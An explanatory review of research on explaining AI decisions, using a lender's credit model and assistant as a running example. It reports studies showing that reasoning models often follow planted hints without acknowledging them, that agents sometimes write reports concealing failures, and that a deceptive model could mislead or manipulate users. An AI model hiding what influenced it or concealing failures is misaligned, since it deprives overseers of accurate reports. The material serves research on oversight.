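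People usually read explanations correctly but rarely noticed when the answer they needed was missing. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, which fails in the loan model, for example. Its score falls by 0.06 for every percentage point of debt, but the debt ratio contributes nothing to the score of an applicant whose ratio equals the reference value of 30%.

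More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the interviewees saw all three explanations together, they often kept using their favourite and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't correct them either, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong. One interviewee still preferred to judge importance from the curves after reading the feature attribution.

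The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. A language model interprets the question, but ordinary programs calculate all the figures, and the researchers wrote the descriptions of what each explanation can support.

They tested the chatbot online with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another had a chatbot that described the explanation's limits, and a third had the full chatbot, which also showed a second explanation. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

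| Correctly recognised that the explanation could not answer | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Both additions helped significantly. People who used the full chatbot did better even on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The chatbots could have taught them to do that, since 77.5% of their questions were ones the explanation couldn't answer.

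The size of the effect is less certain, because people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and practised on the kinds of question that appeared in the test. The experiment had no group whose chatbot only showed a second explanation, so the evidence that a second explanation is not enough comes from the nine interviews. Xuan and colleagues measured understanding straight after practice and did not test whether anyone made better decisions. Still, a lender could easily apply the result by adding a sentence to the applicant's table: "These figures show what lowered your score, not what you should change."

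Telling people about an explanation's limits can make the explanation seem worse. People who were given feature attributions and told only about the attributions' limits understood them better than people who were told nothing, but rated them as less detailed.

### What counts as a language model's explanation

Suppose the lender also gives its officers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads an applicant's file, recommends refusing the loan and gives a reason. An officer who wants to understand the recommendation could look at four things.

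| What she looks at | What it can tell her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason, such as "her debt ratio is too high" | The justification she can pass on or dispute | Whether the debt ratio affected the recommendation |
| The reasoning text that the model wrote before answering | Intermediate steps, and sometimes influences missing from the answer | Any influence the model did not write down |
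| The sources, such as a link to the bank's record | Whether a claim about the applicant is true | Whether the model used that record or ignored another |
| The internal computation | What produced the recommendation | What it means in words, which somebody has to interpret |

Researchers call the reasoning text a "chain of thought". It is more text from the same model, although it looks like a record of the computation, and it can leave out things that influenced the model. A good source lets the officer check the assistant's claim without knowing what led to it. If the bank's record shows no missed payment, the officer knows that the claim is false.

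Researchers who study a language model's internal computation usually translate it into something smaller and easier to read, such as a diagram of connected concepts. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn that readers may mistake the researchers' concepts for the model's own. They accept that such diagrams can help with analysis and debugging, but doubt that the diagrams help people in everyday use.

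### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another language model judged whether the first model's reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint.

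Hints added as text changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It did not depend much on a model's size. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
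| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention the kinds of influence most likely to be found in an office. If a note in the applicant's file reads "senior officer recommends refusal", the assistant might follow it but cite only the debt ratio. The loan officer would then think she had an independent second opinion.

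People who see only the final answer may learn even less. A keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally, but part of it may arise because the prompt told the models to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a developer who can read the reasoning text has better evidence than an applicant who receives a two-line answer.

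These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young used keywords first and a panel of language models only for unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For the professor hint, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a model's output can mention a professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion. Some models' answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

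No single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasons are, because results vary between experiments and types of hint. Young adapted the hints from an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested tutors), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

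Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can help people spot unsafe behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's computation exactly. A developer who reads "the grading program expects this answer" has found a real problem. But the absence of anything suspicious in the text is weak evidence that nothing suspicious influenced the model.

### Why a fluent reason may not help

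The plausible reason a language model writes for an answer may not be what produced that answer. Yet the experiments on decision-making found that even explanations written in neutral prose can lead people to follow wrong predictions more often.

Pafla and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps people work out what would happen if something changed. They illustrate this with an imagined clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. Patients get 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65. They lose 1 point if there is a clear cause other than the heart. Those with at least 2 points go to the specialist.

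A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. A blood test showing raised troponin raises the score to 2.5 and changes the decision, as anyone in the clinic could have predicted. The clinic then tries a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, the chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture.

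The reply "it depends" could be accurate, because one test result may matter more for some patients than for others, but the doctor can't tell whether it is accurate or evasive. She could check by changing the result, running the chatbot several times and comparing its recommendations. The lender can test its assistant in the same way. If the assistant cites the debt ratio as the reason for refusal but still recommends refusal when the ratio falls from 45% to 10%, its explanation was at best incomplete.

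### What different people need from an agent

An AI agent takes many steps, so an explanation of its final answer may not cover the step that went wrong. Suppose the lender's agent accidentally fetches the payment history of another customer with the same name as the applicant. It then calculates the applicant's score, writes a refusal letter and sends it without making another mistake. Its explanation that the score was low because of a missed payment is correct but doesn't mention that the other customer missed the payment.

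| | Developer finding the fault | Loan officer approving the letter | Manager reviewing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Where did the wrong data come in? | Should the agent send this now? | Did the checks work? |
| **Needs** | The inputs and outputs of each step, and a way to rerun it | The letter, the evidence behind it and whether she can undo it | Who approved what, what they saw and which decisions proved wrong |
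| **Could be misled by** | A summary that leaves out the search for records | The fiftieth routine request of the day | A list of approvals that nobody really considered |

XAgen is a tool mainly for people looking for faults. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 people who worked with teams of agents, ten of them technical staff or managers and two experts in other fields. The interviewees complained that raw logs were hard to read and that agents carried on even when a result was clearly wrong. One sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a fix had worked. Another didn't know how to tell which of several agents deserved the credit for a result.

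The tool turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up as the work proceeds. Users can open a step, comment on its output and change the agent's instructions. A separate language model judges whether each task met its goal, taking users' comments into account. The flowchart also shows how often each step has succeeded.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation used both XAgen and an alternative setup, raw logs plus a commercial monitoring tool, to repair two faulty workflows, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They rated XAgen higher than the alternative for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most and the feedback feature least, though the 20-minute sessions gave them little time to see what feedback could achieve.

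The study recorded participants' opinions but did not measure how quickly or accurately they found faults. This matters most for the automatic judge, whose accuracy Wang and colleagues had not yet tested. Participants sometimes copied its reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one considered its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". If the judge attributed a fault to the wrong agent, its fluent reasons could lead a developer to the wrong step.

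The loan officer who has to approve an action has much less time than a developer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make approval harder by producing more material than anyone can review and by asking for approval so often that people stop paying attention. It also cites evidence that experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and that agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. Sending a longer explanation with every request would give the officer even more to review.

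Fewer, better-timed requests may help more. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, give the example of an assistant that may move a routine appointment without asking but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. Similarly, the lender's agent could fetch records without asking but stop to ask before sending a refusal. Mirsky and colleagues also want people to be able to question an agent's assumptions and see how the conclusion changes. The officer could then click on "one missed payment", open the record and notice the wrong date of birth.

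Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating the people who approve actions, and training them to recognise their own fatigue. These proposals are based on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on agents. For the manager, they imply that a record of approvals is not enough. If officers approved 500 letters in a row in two seconds each, the record is evidence that a person was present, but not that anyone checked the letters.

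### A model that learns what its user understands

All these explanations leave people to work out what they have misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose giving part of that job to the language model. During a conversation, it would infer what the user knows and where she is confused, and use this to improve her mental model of the language model. It would also offer clarifications she hadn't asked for.

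They compare this with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone. In one of their imagined examples, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It then sets puzzles that lead her gradually towards a concept no human player has used. In another example, researchers switch off parts of a language model while discussing the effects with it, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

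The most serious objection is that the teacher may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its student and a conversation may miss important behaviour. They therefore consider direct inspection of a model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. However, they think a deceptive model might contradict itself if researchers questioned it while altering those internals. A model that understands its user well can also manipulate her more easily. Mirsky and colleagues note that the ability to reason about other people's beliefs supports both cooperation and deception.

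Another objection is that two people who have different conversations with a model have no common explanation to check or criticise. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary. This would help an auditor only if the summary were accurate, and it would be written by the same model that gave the explanations.

The proposal is also hard to test, because the user's replies shape the explanation she receives. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to play the user in some tests, and also measuring results such as whether developers find faults faster. They report no experiment. The Explanation Navigator study offers some indirect support, since its chatbot used people's questions to detect what they couldn't learn from the explanation, and people did better afterwards even without its help. But that chatbot checked one question at a time against a list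 the researchers had written, and it explained a small credit model rather than itself.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of loan officers the same assistant, except that only one group's version would keep track of what each officer had understood. A week later, the officers would predict the assistant's recommendations on new cases, including some that it gets wrong. The delay matters because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, people can succeed at a task with an agent's help and still keep their misconceptions.
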